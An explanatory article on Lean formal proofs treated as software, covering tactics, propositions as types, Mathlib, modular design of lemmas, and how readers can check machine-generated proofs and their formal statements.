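# Mathematical proofs as software: interfaces, lemmas and the readability of machine-generated proofs

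## Proof assistants and machine-written proofs

A proof assistant is a computer program that lets users write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checks every step. Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, is also a programming language, so a proof in Lean is code. It is stored in a file that imports other files, and it can break when those files change. Programmers separate a component's interface, which others may rely on, from its implementation, which its owner can change without affecting them. In much the same way, other people rely on a theorem's statement, while its proof can change. Lemmas, which are proved statements used as steps towards other results, play roughly the role that functions play in a program.

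For a long time, the comparison between proofs and software mattered mainly to the few people who wrote formal proofs by hand. AI systems now write formal proofs too, some of them millions of lines long. A computer can check a proof of that size, but few people can read it, so the habits programmers have developed for managing large codebases have become relevant to mathematics.

### Journal proofs and formal proofs

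Mathematicians write journal proofs in prose for experts, leaving out steps that a trained reader can supply and citing theorems from other papers. Referees then decide whether the argument convinces them. This process communicates proofs well but checks them less reliably. Freer and Subramanian (2026) write in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from an MIT course, that referees have most trouble with long, fragile arguments and with proofs that rest on many separate cases or on numerical calculation.

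A formal proof must include every step, even conditions such as "this number is not zero" that a mathematician might leave unproved on paper. In a proof assistant, each such condition is a separate claim, and the proof is incomplete until someone proves it. This extra work makes a proof easier to revise as well as more trustworthy. Freer and Subramanian repeat an example from the mathematician Terence Tao, who described improving a constant in a bound from 12 to 11. In a formal proof, the author changes the number and the compiler identifies the lemmas that need another look, whereas the author of a conventional proof would have to reread the paper.

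Formal proofs are harder to read, though, because the file includes steps that an expert would skip, and nothing in the formal language distinguishes them from the idea that makes the proof work.

### Statements, goals and tactics

A complete theorem in Lean can be very short:

```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  rfl
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and, after the colon, its formal statement. The proof follows the word `by`. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) explains theorems of about this size to programmers with no background in Lean. While a user writes a proof, Lean displays the current goal, which is what still needs proving. The user enters commands called tactics, each of which either closes the goal or turns it into something easier.

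The tactic `rfl`, short for reflexivity, closes a goal whose two sides are the same. It succeeds here because Lean unfolds the definitions of 2, 4 and addition until both sides are "the successor of the successor of the successor of the successor of zero". The tactic `rewrite` takes a proof that *a* equals *b* and replaces *a* with *b* throughout the goal. The tactic `exact` closes a goal by naming a fact that already has a proof, so any later theorem that needs 2 + 2 = 4 can cite `two_add_two`.

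One line of tactics can also carry out many proof steps. Freer and Subramanian prove that a one-bit version of the one-time pad, a classical cipher, decrypts correctly. The cipher combines a message bit with a key bit by exclusive-or, and repeating the operation with the same key bit recovers the message bit. Their proof splits on the value of the message bit, then on the value of the key bit, and lets `rfl` compute the four resulting cases. The tactic `simp` goes further and searches for a chain of simplifications. This search can save the proof's author an hour, but a reader of the file sees only the word `simp`.

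Another tactic, `sorry`, marks a missing proof and closes any goal, even a false one such as 2 = 3. Authors use it to sketch a long argument as a series of unproved lemmas, which they then prove one at a time. Abramov likens it to the `any` type in TypeScript, which turns off type checking for a particular value. A file that still contains a `sorry` may look finished when its theorem is still unproved.

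### Propositions as types

Lean can check proofs by machine because it treats them as programs. It relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, under which a proposition is a type and a proof of that proposition is a program of that type.

In ordinary programming, a type is a kind of value, such as a whole number or a list. Compilers use types to catch mistakes, such as passing a list to a function that takes a number. In Lean, the proposition 2 + 2 = 4 is also a type, and its values are its proofs. The proposition 2 = 3 is a type too, but it has no values, so nobody can write a program that produces one.

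The logical connectives then turn into familiar programming constructions. A proof of "A and B" is a pair, made of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. Here is such a function, for the claim that "A and B" implies "B and A":

```
theorem swap_and (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

`Prop` is Lean's name for the type of propositions, and ∧ means "and". The function receives `h`, a proof of "A and B", which is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. It returns the two proofs in the opposite order, which gives a proof of "B and A". Lean treats this routine for swapping the parts of a pair as a proof that the order of the parts of an "and" does not matter. Using a theorem therefore amounts to calling a function. For example, given a proof that 7 is prime and odd, `swap_and`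 returns a proof that 7 is odd and prime.

The same idea covers statements that every number, or some number, has a property. A proof that every number *n* has a property is a function that takes *n* and returns a proof that *n* has it. The type of the result depends on the input, which is why Lean's underlying logic is called dependent type theory. A proof that some number has a property consists of a number and a proof that it has the property. Freer and Subramanian define "*n* is odd" to mean that some *k* satisfies *n* = 2*k* + 1, and they prove that 3 is odd by supplying *k* = 1 and checking the arithmetic.

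Checking a proof therefore means checking that a program has the type its author claims. The tactics in a Lean file are instructions for building that program, and Lean users call the finished program the proof term. Freer and Subramanian write a version of the swapping proof in three styles, once directly and twice with tactics. All three yield the same term, so the choice of style doesn't affect the final check, though it matters a great deal to a human reader.

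### The kernel and the axioms

The final check is done by the kernel, a small component that determines whether a proof term proves a given statement. Lean's standard kernel is about 8,000 lines of code. Everything around it, including the tactics and any AI system that writes them, can be unreliable without doing harm, because the kernel will reject a bad term wherever it came from. Freer and Subramanian compare this to a cryptographic certificate, which may be hard to produce but is easy to verify. This arrangement suits AI systems very well because a model can fail at a proof a thousand times and still need only one attempt that the kernel accepts, provided that the kernel itself has no fault.

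Even a perfect kernel checks a proof relative to its axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three:

- Two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- When a mathematician declares certain objects equivalent and forms the quotient, equivalent objects become equal there. One can construct the integers from pairs of natural numbers in this way.
- From any type that has at least one element, one may choose an element without saying which (the axiom of choice).

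Lean lets a user add more axioms in a single line, even false ones. Abramov adds the axiom 2 = 3 and then proves that 2 + 2 = 6. The `rewrite` tactic turns each 2 in the goal into a 3, the goal becomes 3 + 3 = 6, and `rfl` closes it. A user can prove anything from such a contradiction. To detect added axioms, users can run the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a given theorem depends on, however long the proof. A leftover `sorry` also appears in this list.

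### Mathlib

Hardly anyone proves a theorem from the axioms alone, and most Lean projects start from Mathlib, the main Lean library of mathematics. People review every contribution to it. Freer and Subramanian report that on 31 March 2026 it contained 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), by November it had passed two million lines and covered most of an undergraduate degree, a substantial part of graduate study and some research topics.

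The definitions matter as much as the theorems. If the statement of a new result uses only Mathlib's definitions, experts have already examined those definitions. Where Mathlib has gaps, people formalizing a result must first write the missing definitions, sometimes before they can even state their theorem, and this can take more effort than the theorem does. They have customarily contributed these definitions back to Mathlib, where the next project can use them.

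### Why readability became urgent in 2026

That custom grew up when people wrote nearly all the code. Taylor, a mathematician who has had only about ten hours of classes in Lean, describes how quickly this changed. In February 2026, autoformalization, in which AI translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, was still difficult and produced very poor code. Within a month, Taylor and a collaborator had two of their joint papers in Lean. By November, more than a dozen mathematicians in their circle had verified papers of their own, and one colleague who had never used Lean before March had produced several million lines. Taylor does not think this replaces formalization led by people, which may give the deepest understanding of a theorem because the author has to look for the best statement and the most reusable proof. Taylor uses full autoformalization for the narrower purpose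 of finding out quickly whether a theorem is correct.

The AI companies have worked on a larger scale. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about six times the length of Mathlib. It came to 13 million lines, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom the company had asked to look at the code.

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten new results, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and its model wrote a Lean proof for each. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all written by an unreleased model that had received about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced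 math* that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

One of the best-known results in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement takes only nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. A mathematician can read those lines in a few minutes and needs nothing else to cite the theorem, but they don't explain how the proof works.

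OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction from that paper that was also used in the other two. Similarly, a bug in one software component breaks whatever depends on it. None of the three papers came with Lean code.

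How much of the release did Lean check? OpenAI's announcement gives no number. It mentions formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promises more. The published counts differ because they measure different things:

- Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), an article on a French news site, counted papers whose main result Lean had verified. On 8 October there were 162 of them, or 22% of the 722.
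- Leech and colleagues wrote two days later that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but did not say 42% of what. If they meant the 372 problems, that is about 156, close to the French count.
- On 12 November Xena put the share of papers with some Lean code, of whatever kind, at around 45%, which would be about 325 papers. The same post counted 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code does not state the main theorem of the paper, let alone prove it.

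The 45% is the least informative of these figures for judging whether Lean has checked a paper's headline claim. Better figures are the 162 papers of early October and the 250 or so theorems left in the November count after excluding the 38. Part of the increase may be new code that OpenAI added in between, though counts of theorems and papers are not exactly comparable. For the remaining results, OpenAI cautions in its own notes, which the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) cites, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

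### What a recipient has to find out

Anyone who wants to cite, build on or learn from a machine-written Lean proof has five questions to answer. Software can largely settle one of them, whether the proof holds. The other four need human judgement, and a proof can pass on one question and fail on another.

1. Is it the right statement? The kernel compares a proof with the formal statement and has no access to what the mathematician meant by it.
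2. Is it proved? The code has to compile on the recipient's machine, with no `sorry` and no extra axioms, under a checker that deserves trust.
3. Is it well organised? The kernel will accept one unbroken argument of fifty thousand lines as readily as a set of short lemmas that other people can cite.
4. Can it be maintained? Lean and Mathlib keep changing, and a proof that compiles today may stop compiling after an update unless somebody repairs it.
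5. Can anyone follow it? A mathematician may accept a theorem because the kernel accepted its proof, and still be unable to tell a colleague why it is true.

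## How a proof resembles a program, and where the resemblance ends

Since the early 1970s, programmers have argued about how to organise code that is too large for one person to hold in their head. Their answers could help someone who receives a long machine-written proof, but only to the extent that proofs behave like programs. The theorem that there are infinitely many primes is a small example, but it is enough to test this. Its proof uses the lemma that every integer above 1 has a prime factor.

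### A theorem and its lemma

A common version of Euclid's proof takes any number *N* and finds a prime larger than *N*. It multiplies all the numbers from 1 to *N* to get *N*!, then adds 1. By the lemma, *N*! + 1 has a prime factor *p*. If *p* were at most *N*, it would divide *N*!, so it would also divide the difference between *N*! + 1 and *N*!, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so *p* is larger than *N*.

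In Lean the two statements, without their proofs, look like this:

```
theorem exists_prime_factor (n : ℕ) (h : 1 < n) :
    ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ p ∣ n

theorem infinitely_many_primes (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ N < p
```

Here ℕ is the type of natural numbers, ∃ means "there exists" and the vertical bar means "divides". The lemma works like a function with two arguments, a number *n* and a proof `h` that *n* is greater than 1. Euclid's proof calls it with *N*! + 1 and a proof that *N*! + 1 is greater than 1.

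An author can prove the lemma in at least two ways, and can swap one proof for the other without changing Euclid's proof. The first proof uses induction. Either *n* is prime, and is its own prime factor, or *n* is a product of two smaller numbers above 1, which have prime factors by the induction hypothesis, and those factors also divide *n*. The second proof takes the smallest divisor of *n* above 1. That divisor must be prime, because any smaller divisor of it above 1 would also divide *n*.

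Changes to the statement are riskier. Suppose someone restricts the lemma to integers above 2. Euclid's proof applies the lemma to *N*! + 1, which equals 2 when *N* is 0 or 1, so it now has to show that 2 is greater than 2, and Lean rejects it. Making the lemma more general can also break a proof that uses it. Every prime divides 0, so the lemma also holds for 0, and an author might relax the condition from "*n* is above 1" to "*n* is not 1". The old call still supplies a proof of `1 < n` where the new lemma requires a proof of `n ≠ 1`, so somebody has to add the missing step.

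The parts of the comparison line up as follows:

| In a program | In mathematics | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface of a function | Statement of a theorem or lemma | "Every integer above 1 has a prime factor" |
| Implementation | Proof | The induction, or the smallest-divisor argument |
| Internal function | Lemma that serves a larger proof | `exists_prime_factor` |
| Module | Definition with its basic results | "Prime", with the standard facts about primes |

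Avigad (2017), in *Modularity in mathematics*, describes the first two rows as encapsulation, the programmer's term for letting people use a component without knowing how it works inside. Anyone can use a theorem knowing only what it states and that somebody has proved it. Avigad adds that mathematics would be unworkable if people had to repeat a theorem's proof each time they used it. Theorems are better encapsulated than functions in one respect. Users of a sorting routine notice if a new version runs more slowly, but a new proof of a lemma doesn't change what the lemma's users can prove, even if it takes longer to check.

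### One hidden decision per module

Dividing a program into parts with interfaces doesn't guarantee that the parts are easy to change. Parnas (1972) showed this in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* with a small program that produces an index. The program reads lines of text, forms every variant of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists the variants alphabetically.

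Parnas divided the program in two ways. The first had one module for each step (reading, shifting, sorting and printing the lines) and a fifth to run the other four. In the second, each module hid a design decision from the others. For example, one module stored the text and offered functions such as "return character *c* of word *w* in line *r*". The other modules called these functions and had no direct access to the storage.

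Parnas then considered some changes that a programmer might want to make. The original design packed four characters into each unit of the computer's memory. Changing the packing affects every module under the first division, because they all use the stored format directly, but only the storage module under the second. Parnas advised starting from the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and designing each module to hide one of them.

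Parnas pointed out that the two versions could be identical once assembled into a running program. They differ in the form that people read and modify. Similarly, a successful check by Lean's kernel is no evidence that a proof is well organised.

Parnas also found a mistake in the better design. The shifting module's interface specified a particular order for the variants. No user needed that order, and specifying it ruled out an implementation that produced the variants already sorted. A lemma can also be stronger than its users need. If `exists_prime_factor` gave the *smallest* prime factor, the proof by induction would no longer be enough, and Euclid's proof would not benefit.

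### Coupling and cohesion

*Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974) supplied two terms for judging a division into modules. Coupling is the strength of the connections between modules. It should be low because changes and errors travel along those connections, so a repair in one place can cause a fault in another. Calling another module by name couples the two less tightly than referring to something inside it. Cohesion is how closely the contents of a single module belong together, and it should be high. On the paper's six-level scale, the pieces of a module at the lowest level have no meaningful relationship, while those at the highest level all serve one function. To test whether a module has a single function, the paper suggests describing its purpose in one sentence and examining the sentence.

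A lemma's statement is a sentence that gives the fact the lemma proves. In *Lean Census*, a statistical comparison of human-written and AI-generated Lean libraries, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) apply the software terms cohesion and coupling to proofs. They regard a lemma that states one fact as fully cohesive, and a long proof full of inline claims as less cohesive because it bundles several facts that could each be a lemma. In their account, coupling shows in the arguments a statement requires and in how often proofs unfold definitions, which means replacing a defined term with its definition.

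Stevens and colleagues were especially wary of data that many modules share. By their count, three modules with 25 variables in common have 150 paths along which a change or an error can spread, one for each variable and each ordered pair of modules. Standing assumptions in mathematical papers, such as "in this section *G* is infinite", are similar. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, warn that an author who moves a lemma to another section may have to change its statement, because different assumptions hold there. They class this as accidental complexity, meaning that it comes from the presentation rather than the mathematics and that more work could remove it. Lean makes each assumption part of the theorem that needs it, so anyone who cites the theorem has to supply the assumption.

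Commelin and Topaz learned the value of this discipline while leading the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which finished checking a theorem of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze in Lean in July 2022. Scholze had asked for the check partly because the proof involved more objects than he could keep in his "RAM". About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists worked on it, and few of them needed to follow the whole argument. Contributors stated a definition or theorem, listed the properties that others could rely on, and marked everything unproved with `sorry`. Others could then use the result immediately while somebody else filled in the proof. In the primes example, one person could write Euclid's proof while the lemma was still a `sorry`, and another could prove the lemma without seeing Euclid's proof.

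This also helped when the group had to change a definition. It had a working definition of Ext, a construction from algebra that appears in the main theorem, but then needed a version that applied to sequences of objects as well as to single ones. Commelin and Topaz explain that proofs which use only the listed properties of Ext should still work after such a change, and that Lean identifies any that don't.

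### The real numbers as a module

A definition needs a larger interface than a theorem does. As Avigad observes, a user who knows only that a function takes two natural numbers and returns a third can't tell whether it adds them, multiplies them or finds their greatest common divisor. The user also needs theorems about the function. The mathematical counterpart of one of Parnas's modules is therefore a definition together with its basic results.

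The real numbers are the standard example. Mathlib builds them from Cauchy sequences, which are sequences of fractions whose terms eventually stay as close together as one likes. Two sequences represent the same real number if the difference between them shrinks to zero. Another construction represents each real number by a cut that divides the fractions into a lower and an upper set. According to Asher and Pellegrino, only a few files in Mathlib use the Cauchy sequences. The rest rely on results such as the rules of arithmetic and completeness, the property that the number line has no gaps. Somebody could switch Mathlib to cuts by repairing only those few files.

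Avigad notes that a short list of properties, those of a "complete archimedean ordered field", characterises the real numbers uniquely, apart from the names of the elements. Any two constructions with these properties give the same answer to every question a user can state in terms of them. Mathematics has an advantage here, because software interfaces seldom specify so much, and two programs that meet the same specification may still behave differently.

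Such a list can be hard to find, and Mathlib's contributors have sometimes found one late. Asher and Pellegrino give the example of fraction fields, which generalise how fractions are formed from whole numbers. The contributors first used one particular construction, then replaced it with a property that characterises any fraction field.

Avigad also gives a smaller example of the trade-off such a boundary involves. Two integers *x* and *y* are congruent modulo *m* if *m* divides *x* − *y*. The task is to show that *x*³ + 3*x* + 7 and *y*³ + 3*y* + 7 are then congruent too. The direct proof is to write *x* as *y* + *mz* and multiply everything out, which would be very tedious with *x*³⁰ in place of *x*³. The modular proof starts from five simple facts about divisibility (for instance, a number that divides both *y* and *z* divides their sum) and derives the rules of congruence from them without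 returning to the definition of "divides". This takes longer for the original problem, but it proves the result for every polynomial with integer coefficients.

### How Lean enforces the boundary

On paper, authors keep to these boundaries by habit, but Lean enforces the one around proofs. Commelin and Topaz write that once Lean has checked a theorem, it retains only one bit of information about the proof, which is that the proof is valid. This is called proof irrelevance. Other results can't refer to anything constructed inside the proof, so an author who needs such an object later has to define it outside the proof.

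In November 2025 Mathlib adopted Lean's module system, which applies the same idea to whole files. A module here is a source file that separates public from private information, whereas Parnas used the word for any unit of responsibility. According to *Source Files and Modules* in The Lean Language Reference, names in a module are private unless the author makes them public, and a proof stays private even when its theorem is public. If an author changes only a proof, Lean doesn't need to rebuild any other file. In *Mathlib has moved to the new module system*, Morrison (2025) describes editing a proof in the middle of Mathlib and rebuilding the library in an instant. In the discussion that followed, Sebastian Ullrich reported that the memory needed to build or open Mathlib had fallen by 48%.

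The lemma about prime factors could therefore get a new proof without Lean rebuilding the files that use it, but a new statement would force a rebuild. Adding another public theorem would also force one, even if nobody cites the theorem. A contributor to the discussion explained that a proof can contain an instruction to try a theorem by name and carry on if that fails, so the proof may behave differently once the theorem exists.

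In a 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Niels Voss imagined a file that contains only Fermat's Last Theorem and asked how few public imports it would need. Its private imports would be enormous, since the proof draws on several fields of mathematics, but the statement itself needs little beyond whole numbers and their powers.

Lean protects definitions less thoroughly. An author can publish a definition's name and type but hide its body, so that other files have to rely on theorems about it. Mathlib rarely used this option at first. In January 2026, a contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) remarked that nearly every file still exposed the bodies of its definitions. Morrison had said that the module system would later allow a proper barrier around the Cauchy sequences. At that stage, the boundary around the real numbers depended mostly on contributors' good habits.

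### Readers who want the implementation

*Lean declarations*, a page of documentation for an early version of Lean, justifies hiding proofs on the grounds that users care only whether a proof exists. That describes someone who wants to cite a theorem, but it describes mathematicians in general poorly. The law of quadratic reciprocity connects two questions about a pair of primes: whether the first is a perfect square modulo the second, and whether the second is a perfect square modulo the first. Avigad cites a count of 236 published proofs of it, six of which Gauss published himself. If only the statement mattered, one proof would have been enough. Avigad calls Gauss's original proof, a brute-force induction, "singularly unilluminating". Later proofs used complex numbers, geometry or new algebraic theories, and mathematicians considered a theory more successful if the law followed easily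 from it.

Euclid's proof can also be adapted to prove results that don't follow from its statement. For example, the theorem `infinitely_many_primes` doesn't imply that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, but the same method proves this if one starts from 4 × *N*! − 1. This number leaves remainder 3. Its prime factors are all odd, and they can't all leave remainder 1, because then their product would too. So at least one of them leaves remainder 3, and it is larger than *N* for the same reason as before.

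A proof method can sometimes be stated as a theorem and published, but Commelin and Topaz doubt that this works in general. Their example is a technique for proving facts about graphs and similar objects by reducing them to connected ones. The objects and the meaning of "connected" vary so much that no reasonable single theorem covers all the cases, and they write that "only the proof strategy generalizes."

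They distinguish this from a more ordinary leak, in which a paper cites "the proof of" a lemma because the proof establishes more than the lemma states. For example, the smallest-divisor proof of `exists_prime_factor` shows that if *n* is not prime, then it has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The lemma doesn't state this bound, so anyone who cites the lemma and needs the bound has to do extra work to derive it. In *Formal proofs are not just deduction steps*, a post on the blog Mathematics and Computation, the logician Andrej Bauer complains of a similar practice, in which authors state only that some object exists and then rely on the particular object they built in the proof. Lean rules out both shortcuts, so the author has to publish a stronger lemma or a separate definition, which usually improves the mathematics.

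This leak can be fixed, but nothing inside the formal language can restore a lost method. That loss hardly matters to someone who only needs the theorem as a step in another argument. It is a serious failure of the analogy for someone who hopes to learn from a machine-written proof, because they can't get the method they wanted from an unreadable implementation.

### The case for and against private lemmas

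Programmers hide helper functions because once outsiders depend on one, its owner can't change its behaviour without breaking their code. This reason is weaker for lemmas, because a true lemma stays true. *Mathematics and language* (2015) argues that mathematicians preserve old results better than programmers preserve code, which has to survive changes to compilers, operating systems and libraries. A formal lemma is also code, and somebody may have to rename or restate it when the library changes, but its owner will rarely need to change what it means.

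A lemma can also be useful beyond the theorem it was written to prove. In 1761 Euler published a proof of what is now called Fermat's little theorem: if a prime *p* does not divide *a*, then *a* to the power *p* − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by *p*. In one step, he shows that if the remainders left by the powers of *a* don't include every nonzero remainder, multiplying them all by a missing one gives an equally large set of new remainders. This step was part of a long calculation about remainders, in a form that no other proof could cite. Avigad rewrites it using only the general rules of a group, a set with an operation that behaves like reversible multiplication. The result is Lagrange's theorem, which says that the size of a subgroup divides the size of any finite group that contains it, and which has applications far from arithmetic.

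Avigad and Morris, in *Character and object* (2014), find the same benefit in later versions of Dirichlet's proof that suitable arithmetic progressions contain infinitely many primes. The proof uses special functions called characters. When mathematicians began to prove the properties of characters separately, the main proof became easier to check and the separate results could be used for other purposes.

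Even so, Joseph Myers made a case for private lemmas in the discussion of Mathlib's new module system. He was thinking of Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs, where authors often leave behind lemmas that only an earlier draft needed. If only the one or two main results in a file are public, software can find private lemmas that nothing uses, and the author can safely delete them. Myers thinks little of value should be lost, because a lemma of general interest belongs in the main library.

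That last step relies on someone having already picked out the general lemmas. Mathlib has reviewers who can do this, but a machine-written proof of a million lines may have had none. Asher and Pellegrino also found that AI-generated libraries mark many more of their declarations private than Mathlib does. In a proof like that, it makes more sense to publish a lemma by default and hide it only if its statement mentions objects that exist just for that proof. By this rule, `exists_prime_factor` is public, while the observation that *N*! + 1 is greater than 1 can stay inside Euclid's proof.

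This difference between lemmas and helper functions is one of the less troublesome, because anyone who can edit the file can make a private lemma public by changing a word or two. A useful fact in the middle of a long proof is harder to reuse, because somebody first has to turn it into a lemma.

### Definitions that leak

A theorem's statement is an incomplete interface, because its meaning depends on the definitions it mentions. Suppose a library's maintainers changed the definition of "prime" to include 1. The text of `exists_prime_factor` would stay the same, but the lemma would become trivial, since 1 divides everything. Lean would catch this change by rejecting Euclid's proof, which depends on the fact that no prime divides 1. With a subtler mistake in a definition, every proof might still pass even though the theorems that use the definition were about the wrong objects.

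The more definitions a theorem depends on, the harder it is to rule out a wrong one. Commelin and Topaz report that the main result of the Liquid Tensor Experiment depends on several thousand definitions, most of them from Mathlib. The theorem says that certain Ext groups are zero. They point out that a malicious contributor could have made it trivially true by defining Ext to be zero in every case. An honest contributor could have done something similar by accident.

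A proof can also depend on the body of a definition instead of the theorems about it. Just after Mathlib moved to the module system, Junyan Xu found that a one-line proof that the base-2 logarithm of 1 is 0 had stopped working. The proof used `rfl`, which succeeds only if Lean can unfold the logarithm and compute it, and the new system hid the logarithm's body. Another user advised Xu to rewrite with a theorem about the logarithm. Xu was worried that some other code needed to compute with it, and proposed a change to Lean that would expose the body again. Software users sometimes make the same kind of request when they have come to rely on an internal detail and want the maintainer to support it officially.

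Programmers have no complete solution to such leaks either, and Avigad notes that "interface" has no single meaning in computer science. But a faulty definition is the most serious problem for someone who has just received a machine-written proof, because they lack one of the main ways programmers discover such faults.

### Checking without running

A programmer who has misunderstood what a function should do can often find out by running it on a few inputs and looking at the results. A proof in Lean is also a program, by the Curry–Howard correspondence, but its users don't normally run it, so they lack this way of finding misunderstandings.

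Euclid's argument does contain a procedure. For *N* = 3 it gives 3! + 1 = 7, which is prime, and for *N* = 4 it gives 4! + 1 = 25, whose only prime factor is 5. But a program can't extract these primes from `infinitely_many_primes`, because Lean retains only the fact that such a prime exists. To compute them, one has to define a function that does so and then prove that it is correct. Bauer thinks traditional logic obscures this difference between computing and proving. He writes that one can prove 2 + 2 = 4 by a series of deductions, but one must already have calculated the 4 to know what to prove.

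A checked proof is a much stronger guarantee of correctness than a set of tests, because it covers every *N* rather than only the inputs that somebody tried. But tests can also reveal that a specification doesn't mean what its author intended, which a successful proof check does not.

Commelin and Topaz tested the definitions. For each object in their main theorem, the project collected short examples and lemmas that a mathematician would expect to hold. They compare these collections to software test suites. One collection shows that Lean's real numbers have the expected order and completeness properties. Another calculates a particular Ext group and obtains the textbook answer, the integers modulo *n*. If a contributor had defined Ext to be zero in every case, that calculation would have failed for any *n* above 1.

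## Checking that the formal statement says what was claimed

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, so a person has to compare the two. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, readers of *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, discussed how far to trust the Lean proof. One reader had asked better-informed people and got the impression that faults in Lean itself only mattered in adversarial examples, and that a wrongly coded statement was a more likely failure.

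### Reading a statement and its definitions

Someone who receives a Lean repository can check the statement in four steps:

1. **Find the headline statement.** Most repositories have one main theorem. Lean's `#check` command prints its full statement, including assumptions that the author declared earlier in the file.
2. **Trace the definitions.** Look up every term in the statement, then every term in those definitions, and so on. Lean lets authors give familiar symbols new meanings, so the symbols need looking up too. The reader can skip all the proofs, because they don't affect what the statement means.
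3. **Set aside the definitions that come from Mathlib.** Reviewers have already examined those. The remaining definitions are new, and someone has to read them line by line.
4. **Compare the result with the paper's theorem.** Check which objects it covers, whether it covers all of them or only some, what it assumes, and how strong its conclusion is.

The third step leaves almost nothing to read for OpenAI's nine-line statement about the zeta function. Other statements are much harder to check, and even a one-line statement can be wrong.

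### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. In the Xena post, Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance. Here is an equivalent one:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This definition compiles, but the claim it names is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3 is a counterexample, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the definition because it only names the claim, which need not be true. To fix it, the author has to require that *a*, *b* and *c* be greater than 0.

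Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, because no proof of it can compile. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author had added the missing conditions but written "for some *n*" instead of "for every *n*". It would then be enough to prove the case *n* = 3, which mathematicians settled long before the full theorem. Lean would accept the proof, and the repository would contain a valid theorem named `Fermat` that is far weaker than Fermat's Last Theorem.

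Mathlib's definitions can also mislead a reader who doesn't know their conventions. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib uses default values where a mathematician would call the result undefined. For example, 1 divided by 0 is 0 in Mathlib.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a default value can hide a meaningless claim. A textbook might define *n* as the least natural number for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers, then set *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and claim that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. There is no such *n*, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution, so *r* doesn't exist either. But a translation that uses Mathlib's function `sInf` for "the least element of a set" compiles without errors. For an empty set of natural numbers, `sInf` returns 0, so *n* becomes 0, *r* becomes 1,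 and Lean proves the identity for that *r*.

All the definitions behind `sInf` have passed Mathlib's review, and none of them is wrong. The translator used `sInf` where its default value changed the statement's meaning. So readers need to check that the statement uses Mathlib's definitions correctly, which takes some experience with the library.

### Statements with thousands of lines behind them

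Buzzard writes that an expert in Lean can usually compare a formal statement with a paper quickly, but that gaps in Mathlib can make the job enormous. One of his examples is the Hodge conjecture, which is about how the shape of a space relates to the equations that define it. By November 2026, somebody had submitted a statement of it to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures stated in Lean. The statement relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code because Mathlib lacked several of the concepts it needed. One of these was the cycle class map, which assigns a topological object to each part of a space that equations can describe.

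Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all other finite groups. According to the classification, each finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof, and the statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library.

The statement takes up five lines, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 other files in Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacked.

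Treating the proof as software helps because the reader then has to read only about 2% of the imported code. That is still 5,600 lines, and the reader has to know group theory as well as Lean. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

### What a successful proof reveals about the definitions

Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it, since many possible mistakes would make the statement false and therefore unprovable. For example, if the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The theorem states that the list is complete, so it would be false, and Lean would accept no proof of it. The misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem is also unprovable because it is false.

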